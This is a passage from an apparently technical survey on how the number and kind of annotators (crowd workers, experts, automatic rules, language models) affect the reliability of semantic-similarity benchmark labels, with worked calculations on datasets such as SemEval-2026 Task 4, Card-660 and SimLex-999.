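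$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5/k}}$$

| Annotators per item | Reliability of the label | Correlation with true similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.89 |

As annotators are added, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with true similarity approaches only 0.89. The shared misunderstanding also raises the correlation between two annotators from 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 to 0.5.

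The judgments a panel shares may reflect its population and time rather than a mistake. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) compares the first round of WordSim-353 ratings with two rounds from almost 20 years later. Agreement within each round was similar (0.59, 0.57 and 0.50), and about 12 raters would have been enough for reliable labels in the first round. But the scores for some pairs changed dramatically. The later raters scored "Maradona"/"football" and "Arafat"/"peace" very low, while the first raters had scored both pairs higher. More raters in the first round would have come from the same population at the same time, so the average scores would have stayed near the old values.

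Annotators sometimes fall into two camps. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulates this for annotators who mark objects in images. Agreement rose steeply with the first few annotators and only slowly beyond six to eight. When two sizable groups followed opposing conventions, for instance three annotators against three, agreement remained noticeably lower even in larger panels. In a similarity benchmark, the average rating across two such camps depends on how many members of each the researchers happened to recruit, and may be one that no annotator would give.

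### Votes and the story triples

When annotators choose between two answers, there is nothing to average. Wong and Paritosh know of no counterpart to the Spearman-Brown formula for majority votes, but the arithmetic is easy if every annotator is right with the same probability *p* and their errors are independent. The majority of three is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For *p* = 0.78, this comes to 88%, and the majority of five is right 93% of the time.

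In practice nobody knows *p*, because nobody knows the right answers. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating both. It starts with the majority vote as a provisional answer for each item and counts how often each annotator departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the annotators who departed less, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

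The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and that paraphrases and non-paraphrases are equally common. If the accurate annotator says "paraphrase" and the other two say "not", the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for "paraphrase" and (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 against, which favours "paraphrase" by 4 to 1. But the method rates annotators by how well they agree with one another, so if most of them share a misunderstanding, the person who followed the instructions will get the lowest weight.

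Hatzel and colleagues used a simplified version of this method to estimate how good the story-similarity labels of SemEval-2026 Task 4 are. They had kept only triples on which two language models disagreed, because such models did very well in pilot annotations without any training examples, and people did only slightly better. Exactly one of the two models matches the gold label on each remaining triple, so their filtering answers would average 50% accuracy however good the models are. Scores on this benchmark are weak evidence of how well a model compares ordinary stories.

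The annotators agreed on 831 of the 1,237 triples and disagreed on 406, or 32.8%. They chose the first story about 58% of the time, so they would disagree on 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 48.7% of triples by chance. This gives an alpha of 1 − 0.328/0.487 = 0.33, which matches the published value.

A short calculation reproduces the rest of the published estimates. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

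$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \frac{831}{1237} = 0.672$$

and *p* is 0.79. This ignores the annotators' preference for the first story. If the correct story comes first in half of the triples, a 58% preference means that an annotator is right with probability *p* + 0.08 when it comes first and *p* − 0.08 when it comes second. Averaging over the two cases changes the equation to

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 + 2(0.08)^2 = 0.672$$

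and *p* falls to 0.782, which is the 78% that Hatzel and colleagues report. The share of agreed labels that are right is

$$\frac{p^2 + 0.08^2}{0.672} = 0.92$$

which matches their figure of almost 92%. Both annotators saw the two stories in the same order, so they shared the bias. By the same calculation, their joint choice is right about 96% of the time when they agreed on the second story but only 89% when they agreed on the first. The organisers shuffled the order again before release so that systems couldn't exploit the bias. They acknowledge that this lowers the quality of the data.

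On the 208 triples where a third annotator broke the tie, the first two votes cancel out if all annotators are equally accurate, so these labels are only as good as one person's choice, 78%. Over the 1,039 triples in the dataset,

$$\frac{831 \times 0.92 + 208 \times 0.78}{1039} = 0.89$$

The paper describes the 831 agreed triples as roughly 83% of the final data, but 831 out of 1,039 is 80%. Using 83% would change the result only from 89.2% to 89.6%.

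Hatzel and colleagues call 89% an upper bound because the calculation assumes that all triples are equally difficult. Suppose instead that everyone gets the same 34% of the triples right and guesses at random on the rest. Two annotators would again agree 67% of the time, but only 76% of the agreed labels and half of the tie-broken ones would be right. Overall, 70% of the labels would be right.

The results of the competition make this extreme case unlikely. If 70% of the labels were right and the rest were wrong at random, even a perfect system would match only about 70% of them. *COGNAC at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Erana, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which takes a majority vote over several answers from a language model and treats close votes separately. It matched 78% of the labels on 400 test triples, with a standard error of about two points. Unless the system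 shares the annotators' mistakes, between 78% and 89% of the labels are probably right.

On average, the 44 submitted systems matched the labels of 60% of the 74 test triples with a tie-broken label and 68% of the others. The tie-broken triples may be harder, but poorer labels could account for most of the gap. If 78% of the tie-broken labels and 92% of the agreed ones were correct, systems that were equally good at both kinds of triple and matched 68% of the agreed labels would match about 62% of the tie-broken ones.

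Two participating teams annotated some of the triples again. The winning team redid the 39 triples in the sample set, and another team had three people label 50 triples and state how confident they were. Agreement among the new annotators was almost the same as in the original work, with alphas of 0.31 and 0.32, so the low alpha wasn't peculiar to the 12 people the organisers had hired. The winning team also reported that language models matched the gold labels better than its own human annotators did.

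Mistakes in both the annotators' answers and the labels help explain that finding. A person who is right 78% of the time would match only about 72% of labels that are themselves right 89% of the time. Hatzel and colleagues describe the winning system as roughly on a par with individual annotators, since both figures are 78%. But the annotators' figure estimates how often they find the right answer, while the system's is the share of imperfect labels it matched. On the organisers' own assumptions, a system that matches 78% of such labels is right about 86% of the time, well above a single annotator. The re-annotation also suggests that the system is more accurate than a single annotator, but this evidence is weak because it covers only 39 triples.

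Annotators who chose the same story didn't necessarily have the same reasons. Annotators could tick which of three aspects had contributed significantly to their choice. Their agreement on these aspects was close to chance, with alphas of 0.05 for abstract theme, 0.07 for course of action and 0.11 for outcomes. The alpha for theme means little, since annotators ticked theme in 98.6% of decisions.

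### More items or more annotators per item

The winner of the story task led the next system by 2.25 points, about one standard error on 400 triples. A fourth or fifth vote on each triple would improve the labels but leave most of that error, which comes from the choice of triples. With a fixed budget, adding annotators per item also reduces the number of items.

The two formulas above can be applied to a benchmark scored by correlation that has a budget of 1,000 ratings, with *r* = 0.5, and compares two models whose true correlations with the shared values are 0.8 and 0.7. The standard error of a correlation *ρ* over *n* items is roughly (1 − *ρ*²)/√*n*.

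| Items × annotators | Expected score of the better model | Its expected lead | Standard error of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.57 | 0.071 | 0.022 |
| 200 × 5 | 0.73 | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.76 | 0.095 | 0.042 |

With ten annotators per item, the scores are much higher and the lead is somewhat larger. But the lead is only 2.3 standard errors, compared with 3.3 under single annotation, so single annotation separates the two models best despite having the noisiest labels. The calculation leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the items, and it ignores that part of the error cancels when both models are tested on the same items. Single annotation alone also provides no way to estimate *r*, but adding a second annotator on a random sample of items would solve that at little cost.

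Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*. They fitted response distributions to several datasets with multiple labels per item, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensiveness and tweets about jobs. They then simulated two models of different quality and looked for combinations of items and raters that were enough to detect the difference at the 5% significance level. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one performance measure, and the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

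The best split between items and raters depends on the measure, which may explain the apparent conflict with the table. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the work, that adding items helps more when a model only has to match the majority vote, while adding raters helps more when it has to reproduce the whole spread of opinion. Most similarity benchmarks score a model against one number or one vote per item, so they are closer to the majority-vote case. A benchmark that tests whether a model can identify which pairs people disagree about would need ten or more raters.

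The best numbers of items and raters also vary a lot between datasets. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) lists the smallest budgets that detected a simulated difference between two models. With mean absolute error as the metric, 200 items with one rating each were enough on the hate-speech dataset MHS. On the toxicity data, the smallest budget was 500 ratings, with 50 raters for each of ten items. Ten items could hardly represent all the ways two sentences can be similar, though they may be enough for a significance test.

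These simulations may also be too optimistic, because many of them draw every rating as if from a new person. Real raters label many items, and their leniency carries over from one to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulates this and finds that significant results need larger annotation budgets. For mean absolute error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot data and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

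Evidence from emotion labels supports spreading ratings across more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examines how well a few people's labels predict those of the rest of the panel. In three dialogue datasets, a second additional label on the same item improved the forecast by only a third to two-fifths as much as the first. Spreading a fixed number of labels evenly across items did better than concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budget levels tested, significantly so at 14. The paper cautions that this result may not hold for every annotation project, and none of its datasets is about similarity.

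### Extra annotators for contested items

Spreading ratings evenly across items still wastes some on items that everybody finds easy. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) looked for a better way to allocate ratings. Their annotators read exchanges from television and radio interviews and decided whether the host had paraphrased the guest. For instance, a guest says that he will be commentating on a papal mass for the 20th time, and the host replies, "Yes, you've been doing this for a while now."

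They first had 20 or 21 trained crowd workers judge each of 100 exchanges. With so many votes on record, they could replay the annotation under different rules and see what each would have cost. They tried a fixed number of annotators for every exchange, recruiting until a certain number agreed, and recruiting until the entropy of the votes fell below a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the votes are split. If a share *q* of the annotators say "paraphrase", it is

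$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split. A rule had to use no more than eight annotators per exchange on average, match the majority of the full panel at least 90% of the time, and reach 0.7 on Wong and Paritosh's measure of reliability for combined labels. Rules that adapted to the votes gave better value than a fixed number. Wegmann and colleagues chose to start with three annotators and to add more, up to 15, until the entropy was below 0.8.

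| Votes so far | Entropy | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 0 | Stop |
| 2–1 | 0.92 | Add an annotator |
| 3–1 | 0.81 | Add an annotator |
| 4–1 | 0.72 | Stop |

In the simulation, the rule needed an average of 6.8 annotators per exchange. When Wegmann and colleagues applied it to 500 new exchanges, the averages were 5.7 for a random sample and 7.5 for a set rich in likely paraphrases. The total was about 3,570 judgments, less than half of the 7,500 needed with 15 annotators per exchange.

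The 90% match somewhat overstates how well the rule works, because the votes it used also counted toward the full panel's majority, and Wegmann and colleagues chose the rule on the same 100 exchanges. Extra votes also can't settle every case. In one exchange, the guest says, "Maybe the money will help", and the host answers, "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. If 45% of all comparable annotators would do so, a panel of three would label it a paraphrase 43% of the time, and a panel of 15 would do so 35% of the time. For an item like this, the share of votes is more informative than the majority label.

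Martinez Iraola and Jimeno Yepes (2021), in *Single versus Multiple Annotation for Named Entity Recognition of Mutations*, used model errors to choose which items should get a second annotator. Their data were 1,331 sentences from medical abstracts in which experts had marked genetic mutations. In 207 of the sentences (15.6%), one expert's labels differed from those that two experts agreed on after discussion. The study ranked sentences by their similarity to others on which a model had made errors. With the best combination of model and similarity measure, 29% of the top 100 sentences had a label that needed changing, nearly twice the rate of a random choice. In the top 500, the rate fell to 20%, and one of the other combinations did no better than chance. Such a ranking can help find more faulty labels when the budget allows only a few second annotations, but in this study even checking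 500 sentences would have missed about half of them.

Adaptive rules such as Wegmann and colleagues' can miss disagreement. If people are evenly divided over an exchange, the first three annotators still have a one in four chance of agreeing. If they do, the rule stops collecting votes, and a highly contested exchange enters the dataset with a unanimous vote. Anyone who wants to study disagreement in such data should therefore also collect a full panel's votes on a random sample of items.

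## Crowd workers, experts and automatic rules as sources of labels

Averaging more ratings moves a label closer to what a group of annotators has in common, so the label depends on who is in the group. Crowd workers are cheap and mostly work alone, which helps their mistakes cancel out, but benchmark creators often can't tell whether a worker knows the words or has read the guidelines. Experts usually know the words and take more care, but they may have studied together or discussed the task, in which case they agree partly because they share habits. An automatic rule treats every item the same way, but it usually relies on something other than the meaning of the texts, such as the category they were filed under.

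Early evidence favoured crowd workers. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, had them repeat five tasks that already had expert labels or published scores. One task was to rate the similarity of a classic set of 30 word pairs, ranging from "boy" and "lad" to "noon" and "string". Ten workers rated all the pairs in under 11 minutes, for 20 cents in total. Their average ratings correlated at 0.952 with the published scores, nearly the same as the 0.958 found in an earlier study with ten subjects.

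In another task, where people rated how strongly news headlines expressed six emotions, individual experts did better than individual workers. One expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.58 with the mean of five other experts' ratings, while one worker's had 0.42. The average of four workers did about as well as a single expert. Fear was an exception, because even the average of ten workers (0.69) fell short of one expert (0.71).

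The crowd also caught an expert's mistake. Workers had to choose the right meaning of "president" in 177 sentences, and their majority choice differed from the expert label only once. In that sentence, which began "The Egyptian president said he would visit Libya today", the expert had labelled "president" as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers rejected that meaning.

These tasks required little special knowledge. Most English-speaking adults know what a lad is and can tell a head of state from a company director.

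### The Stanford Rare Word dataset

The Stanford Rare Word dataset, whose 2013 paper cites the work of Snow and colleagues, used crowd workers to rate a much harder vocabulary. Each pair combines a word that occurs between 5 and 10,000 times in Wikipedia with a word linked to it in WordNet, a database of word meanings and the relations between them. Workers in the United States rated the pairs from 0 to 10 and indicated which words they didn't know. Dropping pairs that many workers didn't know helped reduce 3,145 candidates to 2,034 pairs. Most of these have ten ratings, but 214 have only seven to nine.

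Asking workers whether they know a word doesn't reveal whether they know the relevant meaning. In *CARD-660*, Pilehvar, Kartsaklis and colleagues (2018) found many labels that suggest they didn't. WordNet lists a submariner as a kind of bluejacket, which is a sailor in the navy, but "submariner" and "bluejacket" have a label of 0.43. "Untruth" and "statement" have a label of 1.22. "Tricolour" and "flag" have a label of 5.80, while "tricolor" and "flag" have one of 0.71.

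Pilehvar and colleagues estimate that 78% of the pairs are in a kind-of relation or WordNet's "similar to" relation. They expected most of these pairs to have high labels and checked this by sorting the whole dataset into quarters.

| Quarter of the dataset, by label | Share of kind-of and "similar to" pairs |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 66% |
| Second | 79% |
| Third | 83% |
| Highest | 85% |

These pairs make up 78% of the dataset, so even if they had the highest labels, they would fill the top three quarters and make up 12% of the lowest. If the labels didn't depend on the relation, the pairs would make up about 78% of each quarter. The actual shares are much closer to the second case.

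This check is itself a crude automatic rule. An untruth is a kind of statement, but so is a compliment, and a careful rater might think that neither is much like statements in general. The paper's example of "decomposition" and "algebra" is also open to doubt. Pilehvar and colleagues attribute the pair's label of 0.75 to workers not knowing the algebraic meaning of "decomposition". But an operation in algebra is related to algebra without being similar to it, so a strict rater who knew that meaning might also have given a low score. The bluejacket and the two spellings are stronger examples.

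Pilehvar and colleagues put the average correlation between two raters at roughly 0.40. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of ten ratings would then have a reliability of

$$\frac{10 \times 0.40}{1 + 9 \times 0.40} = 0.87$$

Having many crowd workers rate a pair doesn't make its label right. If most of them guess that a bluejacket is a piece of clothing, the label will stay low even if more workers rate the pair.

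The flag pairs suggest that the labels may be less repeatable than the formula predicts. Across the dataset, the ratings of a pair have an average variance of 6.34. The mean of ten independent ratings would therefore have a standard error of √(6.34/10) = 0.80, and the difference between two such means would have a standard error of 1.13. The two flag labels differ by 5.09, or 4.5 standard errors, which independent errors would almost never produce. Something probably affected many of one pair's raters at once. An unfamiliar spelling is an unlikely cause, since the workers were in the United States and the American spelling got the lower score. Perhaps they read "tricolor" as an adjective, or perhaps several careless workers happened to rate the same pair.

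The creators also trimmed the ratings. For each pair, they kept only those within one standard deviation of the mean and then averaged the rest. Trimming removes people who click at random, but it can also remove the few who know a word. Suppose that ten workers had rated "bluejacket" and "submariner" as follows:

0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 9

The mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation 3.7, so trimming drops any rating above 6.5. This removes the ratings of the three workers who apparently knew the word, and the label falls to 3/7 = 0.43, the same as the published one. These ratings are invented, but a label that low could easily arise this way. Trimming also makes the remaining ratings look more alike. If the estimate of 0.40 is based on trimmed ratings, agreement among the original ratings was even lower.

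### Card-660

Pilehvar and colleagues built Card-660 as a replacement, with 660 pairs that include slang ("2mrw"), technical terms ("erythroleukemia") and names. The first author gave each rare word a random target score, then looked for a partner word that would give the pair that score, so that the pairs would cover the scale evenly. Eight other people then rated the shuffled pairs without seeing the target scores. All were PhD graduates or students in computational linguistics or related fields, and three were co-authors of the paper.

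| | Stanford Rare Word | Card-660 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of pairs | Random, among words linked in WordNet | By hand, spread evenly over the scale |
| Raters | Crowd workers, 7 to 10 per pair | Eight experts, all rating every pair |
| Unknown words | Raters reported them | Raters had definitions and looked words up |
| Scale | 0 to 10 | 0 to 4, with an example for each point |
| Outlying ratings | Dropped | Returned to the rater for another look |
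| Correlation between two raters | About 0.40 | 0.81 before re-scoring, 0.89 after |

Nearly everything else changed along with the type of rater, so the difference doesn't show that experts are twice as good as crowd workers. The choice of pairs alone could explain a good part of the difference. The correlation between two raters is *V*/(*V* + *D*), so pairs whose shared values vary little (a small *V*) tend to give a low correlation even if the raters are careful (a small *D*).

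Pilehvar and colleagues convert every dataset to a scale from 0 to 10 and report the average variance between raters. Treating this variance as *D* gives a rough value for *V*. SimVerb-3500, which has crowd ratings of common verbs, is a useful third case. Its published pairwise correlation was 0.84, but Pilehvar and colleagues couldn't reproduce it, and the dataset's creators confirmed that the calculation was wrong. The correct figure is 0.612.

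| Dataset | Correlation between two raters | Variance between raters (*D*) | Implied variance of shared values (*V*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Rare Word | 0.40 | 6.34 | 4.2 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.612 | 5.64 | 8.9 |
| Card-660, after re-scoring | 0.889 | 1.47 | 11.8 |

The crowd workers disagreed with one another almost as much on common verbs as on rare words. The correlation is lower for rare words mainly because their shared values vary less. If the raters of Card-660 had disagreed as much as the rare-word crowd did, their correlation would have been 11.8/(11.8 + 6.34) = 0.65. So about half of the gap between 0.40 and 0.89 might come from the spread of the shared values. The choice of pairs doesn't account for all of that half, because workers who don't know the words will also give similar ratings to pairs that should be rated very differently. Nor does it explain why the experts disagreed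 much less than the crowd workers.

Re-scoring accounts for some of the rest. Annotators had to re-examine more carefully any pair they had scored at least one point away from the mean of the other seven, but they could keep their score. Each annotator re-scored 13.8% of the pairs on average. According to Pilehvar and colleagues, most of the disagreements arose because somebody had misread a word, didn't know one of its meanings or had left out a score. Experts evidently make the same kinds of mistakes as crowd workers, but less often.

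Agreement would have risen even if nobody had looked more carefully the second time. The scores sent back were selected for being far from the others, so a fresh attempt would usually land closer. If the shared values are spread evenly over the five points from 0 to 4, their variance is 2, and a correlation of 0.81 implies that the annotators' departures from them had a variance of 0.48. If those departures follow a normal distribution, about 18% of the scores would go back. Replacing them with new scores that are just as error-prone would reduce the variance of the departures to about 0.30 and raise the correlation to 2/2.30 = 0.87. Selection could therefore explain most of the improvement from 0.81 to 0.89. The annotators also knew that a returned score differed from their colleagues' scores, so anyone whose 4 came back could work out that the others had scored the pair lower.

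The correlation of 0.81 before re-scoring is therefore the better measure of what the experts achieved on their own, and it is still high for such difficult words. The dictionaries may partly explain this, since crowd workers who saw the same definitions might also have understood words such as "bluejacket".

The experts' agreement also depends on their shared scale. On the Card-660 scale, "car" and "truck" score 3, "car" and "driver" 2, and "car" and "tarmac" 1. The lower points therefore measure relatedness, as they do on the scale for sentence pairs. Eight people who follow this scale will agree closely, but a researcher who wants to measure only similarity would have to lower many of their scores.

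Isolating the effect of the source requires keeping the pairs and guidelines the same. *Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability* (Kliegr and Zamazal, 2018) provides such data for WordSim-353. One set contains new crowd ratings under the original guidelines, and another has ratings of the same pairs under guidelines about whether the words are interchangeable. For rare words, the equivalent would be to give crowd workers the Card-660 pairs, definitions and guidelines and compare their first ratings with the experts' first ratings.

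### One expert as the standard

When a crowd and an expert label the same items, researchers usually count every difference as the crowd's mistake. *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* does this for its Twitter URL corpus, which has 51,524 pairs of tweets that link to the same news article. For each question, workers saw one tweet and selected which of ten candidates had the same meaning. Six workers answered each question for 3 cents apiece, taking 53 seconds on average. The best 528 of the 876 workers then redid questions that unreliable workers had answered.

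An expert checked 300 of the pairs. Against the expert's labels, the workers' majority vote had a precision of 0.871 (the share of pairs it labeled as paraphrases that the expert labeled the same way) and a recall of 0.787 (the share of the expert's paraphrases that it found). These figures and the kappa of 0.74 imply that the majority and the expert disagreed on roughly 35 pairs. About 23 of these were paraphrases according to the expert only, and about 12 according to the majority only.

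If one treats the majority as correct instead, precision and recall swap, giving the expert a precision of 0.787 and a recall of 0.871, while kappa stays the same. The data can't show whether the workers missed paraphrases or the expert labeled too many pairs as paraphrases. One would expect agreement of about 88% if the expert were always right and the majority were right 88% of the time, but also if both were right 94% of the time and made their mistakes independently.

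The paper's only caveat here is that the figures assume the expert's labels are gold. A single expert has a personal threshold for what counts as a paraphrase, just as a single rater has a personal level of leniency. Having a second expert label the same 300 pairs would have shown how large this problem is. If the two experts also disagreed on about 35 pairs, there would be little reason to blame the crowd.

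*Improving Large-scale Paraphrase Acquisition and Generation* (Dou, Jiang and Xu, 2022), a later paper from the same research group, lists annotation noise among the problems of the earlier Twitter data and describes a new corpus with closer supervision. One author labelled test pairs in advance, and the researchers hid one among every five pairs. Workers saw an explanation when they got a test pair wrong, and had to stay above 85% accuracy on these pairs to continue. On 400 sampled pairs, the majority label of six workers reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.89 against the labels of two experienced in-house annotators. The corresponding figure for the earlier corpus was 0.83.

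The improvement is probably real, but smaller than it looks. F1 tends to be higher when paraphrases are more common, and they make up 54% of the new corpus. At the earlier workers' error rates, a sample that was half paraphrases would already give an F1 of about 0.85. The hidden tests also taught the workers to judge as the author did, so the workers gained some of the shared training that makes experts agree.

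Dou and colleagues also made a smaller corpus with expert labels, which shows how easily a difference in guidelines can be mistaken for a difference in skill. Under the crowd's guidelines, two tweets were paraphrases even if one added new information. For example, "A tsunami hit Haiti" and a sentence saying that 303 people died in the tsunami are close enough for someone following the news. The experts used a stricter definition, because a model that learns to rewrite sentences from such pairs may learn to make up facts. Two experts labelled each pair and discussed their disagreements until they resolved them.

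A model trained on the crowd's labels had a precision of 0.62 on the expert test set, compared with 0.83 for the same model trained on the expert labels. Many of the crowd-trained model's errors are pairs that the workers had good reason to call paraphrases under their instructions, so the lower precision does not necessarily mean that the crowd's work was poor.

### Labels from court records

In *Datasets for Portuguese Legal Semantic Textual Similarity*, da Silva Junior, dos Santos Corval and colleagues (2024) used a rule to label 51,437 pairs of decisions by Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça. The court files its decisions by subject, such as criminal law, and by a narrower category within each subject. It also records which earlier decisions support each of its established legal interpretations.

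| What the court's records show about a pair | Base score |
|---|---|
| Both decisions support the same legal interpretation | 4.5 |
| Both are in the same narrower category | 3 |
| They concern different subjects | 0.5 |

The rule then adds random noise to each score to imitate the variation among human annotators. Unlike human variation, which can reflect how hard a pair is to judge, this noise carries no information. Each of the three groups has about 17,000 pairs, and their order within a group is random, so a model that ranked the pairs in one group perfectly by meaning would get no credit for it.

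To check the rule, da Silva Junior and colleagues asked 27 students on a master's course in law to rate pairs from 0 (not related) to 4 (highly similar). Two students rated each of 100 pairs, and their labels matched for 32. For 22 pairs, one student chose 0 or 1 and the other chose 3 or 4, which the paper calls total divergence. The students' average confidence in their answers was still 3.28 out of 4.

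One of the disputed pairs of court decisions got a 0 and a 3. The first decision is about who bears the burden of proof in a consumer case, and the second is partly about a financial obligation that a borrower's attorney took on in the lender's interest. In both, the court also addressed a complaint that a lower court had failed to deal with all the issues. A third expert thought that this procedural question explained the 3 and that the completely different disputes explained the 0. They preferred the 0 because all such appeals have to deal with the procedural side, so it does little to tell them apart.

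Neither student seems to have misunderstood the texts. Their training let them see two ways of comparing the decisions, but they were asked only how similar the documents were, which left open which comparison to use. A layperson might have missed the procedural similarity. Here, a sentence in the guidelines about how much weight to give procedural matters would probably have improved agreement more than further legal training.

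The rule's labels had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 with the students' labels, measured only on the 32 pairs that both students labelled the same. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 0.14. The pairs on which people agree are probably also the clearest ones, so the rule would probably do worse on the other 68. Da Silva Junior and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the rule can be used with confidence. That may be fair for training a model, where 51,437 rough labels can be more useful than a hundred good ones. In a test set, however, a high score could mean only that a model has learned to predict how the court files its decisions.

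## Labels written by language models

Researchers can use a language model as an annotator by giving it the guidelines and a pair of texts and asking for a numerical rating. This is nearly as cheap as using an automatic rule, but the model works from the texts themselves. In an early test, reported in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, Trott (2024) gave GPT-4 the same instructions as the human raters, one item at a time. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the published scores for SimLex-999 and 0.81 with those for SimVerb-3500. On SimLex-999, one human rater's correlation with the mean of the others was 0.78. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it may have seen the SimLex-999 scores in training, since they had been public for years.

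More recent prompts are longer. People had rated about 9,000 word pairs across all earlier datasets. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed many more for *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models*, so they had three language models label 71,346 pairs. Their prompt defines similarity (being the same type of thing) and relatedness (typically appearing together in different roles). It divides each 0-to-1 scale into seven bands and gives dozens of scored examples. "Cup" and "mug" get 0.90 for similarity and 0.50 for relatedness, while "key" and "lock" get 0.05 and 0.95. Each model scores each pair once, writing two sentences of reasons before giving the two scores. Each label is the mean of the three models' scores.

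Xiao and colleagues chose the prompt and the models by testing them on 659 word pairs that people had rated for both properties. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human scores, ordered from lowest average to highest. The models generated reasons before scores in every row except the third.

| Source of the scores | Similarity | Relatedness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.706 | 0.848 | 0.777 |
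| Qwen-Turbo | 0.814 | 0.801 | 0.808 |
| DeepSeek-V4, scores before reasons | 0.828 | 0.809 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.850 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.879 | 0.837 | 0.858 |
| Mean of DeepSeek, GPT and Qwen | 0.892 | 0.880 | 0.886 |
| The same three and Claude | 0.903 | 0.883 | 0.893 |

A model produces its answer word by word, so reasons can influence the scores only if the model writes them before the scores. One sentence of reasons produced most of the gain, with an average of 0.854. Removing the scale descriptions and examples from the prompt lowered the average from 0.858 to 0.839. Xiao and colleagues tried these variations only with DeepSeek-V4.

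Grok had the highest correlation of any single model for relatedness and by far the lowest for similarity, so a model that does well on one property may do badly on the other. A model's result also depends on which definition of similarity the human scores reflect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 659-pair set gives "breakfast" and "dinner" a similarity of 0.94, because both are meals, while SimLex-999 gives them 0.15.

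### Ten runs of one model

Averaging ten runs of the same model doesn't help as much as averaging ten people, because two parts of the four-part sum, the model's leniency and its particular reading of an item, stay the same in every run. Averaging reduces only the part that varies between runs, and there is hardly any such variation when the temperature (the setting for randomness) is zero.

Suppose that the shared values have a variance *V*, the model's repeated departures a variance *B*, and its run-to-run variation a variance *E*. If these are unrelated, the correlation between the mean of *n* runs and the shared values is

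$$\sqrt{\frac{V}{V + B + E/n}}$$

The table uses *V* = 0.7, *B* = 0.2 and *E* = 0.1. In the second row, the people's departures have the same total variance of 0.3 but are independent from person to person.

| Correlation with the shared values | 1 rating | 10 ratings | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Different people | 0.84 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

If the labels from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.9, a paper that presented this as inter-annotator agreement would make the labels look very reliable. But the correlation measures only how consistently the model repeats itself.

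Real models can be even more repetitive. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had seven open models answer yes-or-no questions about 1,400 political texts, ten times each at a temperature of 1. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer at least once on only 0.9% of the texts on which three human coders agreed and 2.0% of those on which the coders disagreed. The corresponding figures for GPT-OSS-20B were 11% and 41%, so its repeated answers were a better guide to where the coders disagreed.

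*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025), a study of emotion recognition, also found that pooling answers from more people raised accuracy steeply, while pooling answers from GPT-4o, an older model, helped little or not at all. A single answer from GPT-4o was right more often than a single person's, but large groups of people did better than GPT-4o.

Averaging different models works better, since their readings differ to some extent. If the models' scores are about equally spread out, the correlation between the mean of *k* models and the human scores is

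$$\frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\bar c + (1-\bar c)/k}}$$

where *r̄* is the average correlation between one model and the human scores, and *c̄* is the average correlation between two models. Xiao and colleagues' three models have an *r̄* of 0.846 for similarity, and their mean reaches 0.892, which implies a *c̄* of about 0.85. With an unlimited number of such models, the correlation would be 0.846/√0.85, or about 0.92. Three models already come close to that limit. The remaining gap reflects both mistakes that the models share and noise in the human scores. Xiao and colleagues decided against using the fourth model because it was the most expensive and raised the average by only 0.007.

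Nakamura and colleagues found a similar pattern with majority votes. Compared with the average agreement between one model and one person, a majority vote across 13 models raised alpha by 0.07, while a majority vote across only three people raised it by 0.08.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Whether a model can replace a person depends on how well people do at the same task, so a correlation of 0.88 isn't enough to decide. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a procedure for deciding this. The procedure requires at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled.

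1. Leave out one human annotator.
2. For each item, measure how close the model's label is to the labels of the remaining humans, and how close the left-out human's label is. For ratings, the measure is the root mean squared difference. For categories, it is the share of the remaining humans who chose the same label.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the left-out human (ρ_f) and the share on which the human is at least as close as the model (ρ_h). Ties count towards both.
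4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat this for every human and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the humans.

Suppose that three people rate a pair 1, 2 and 4, and the model rates it 2.

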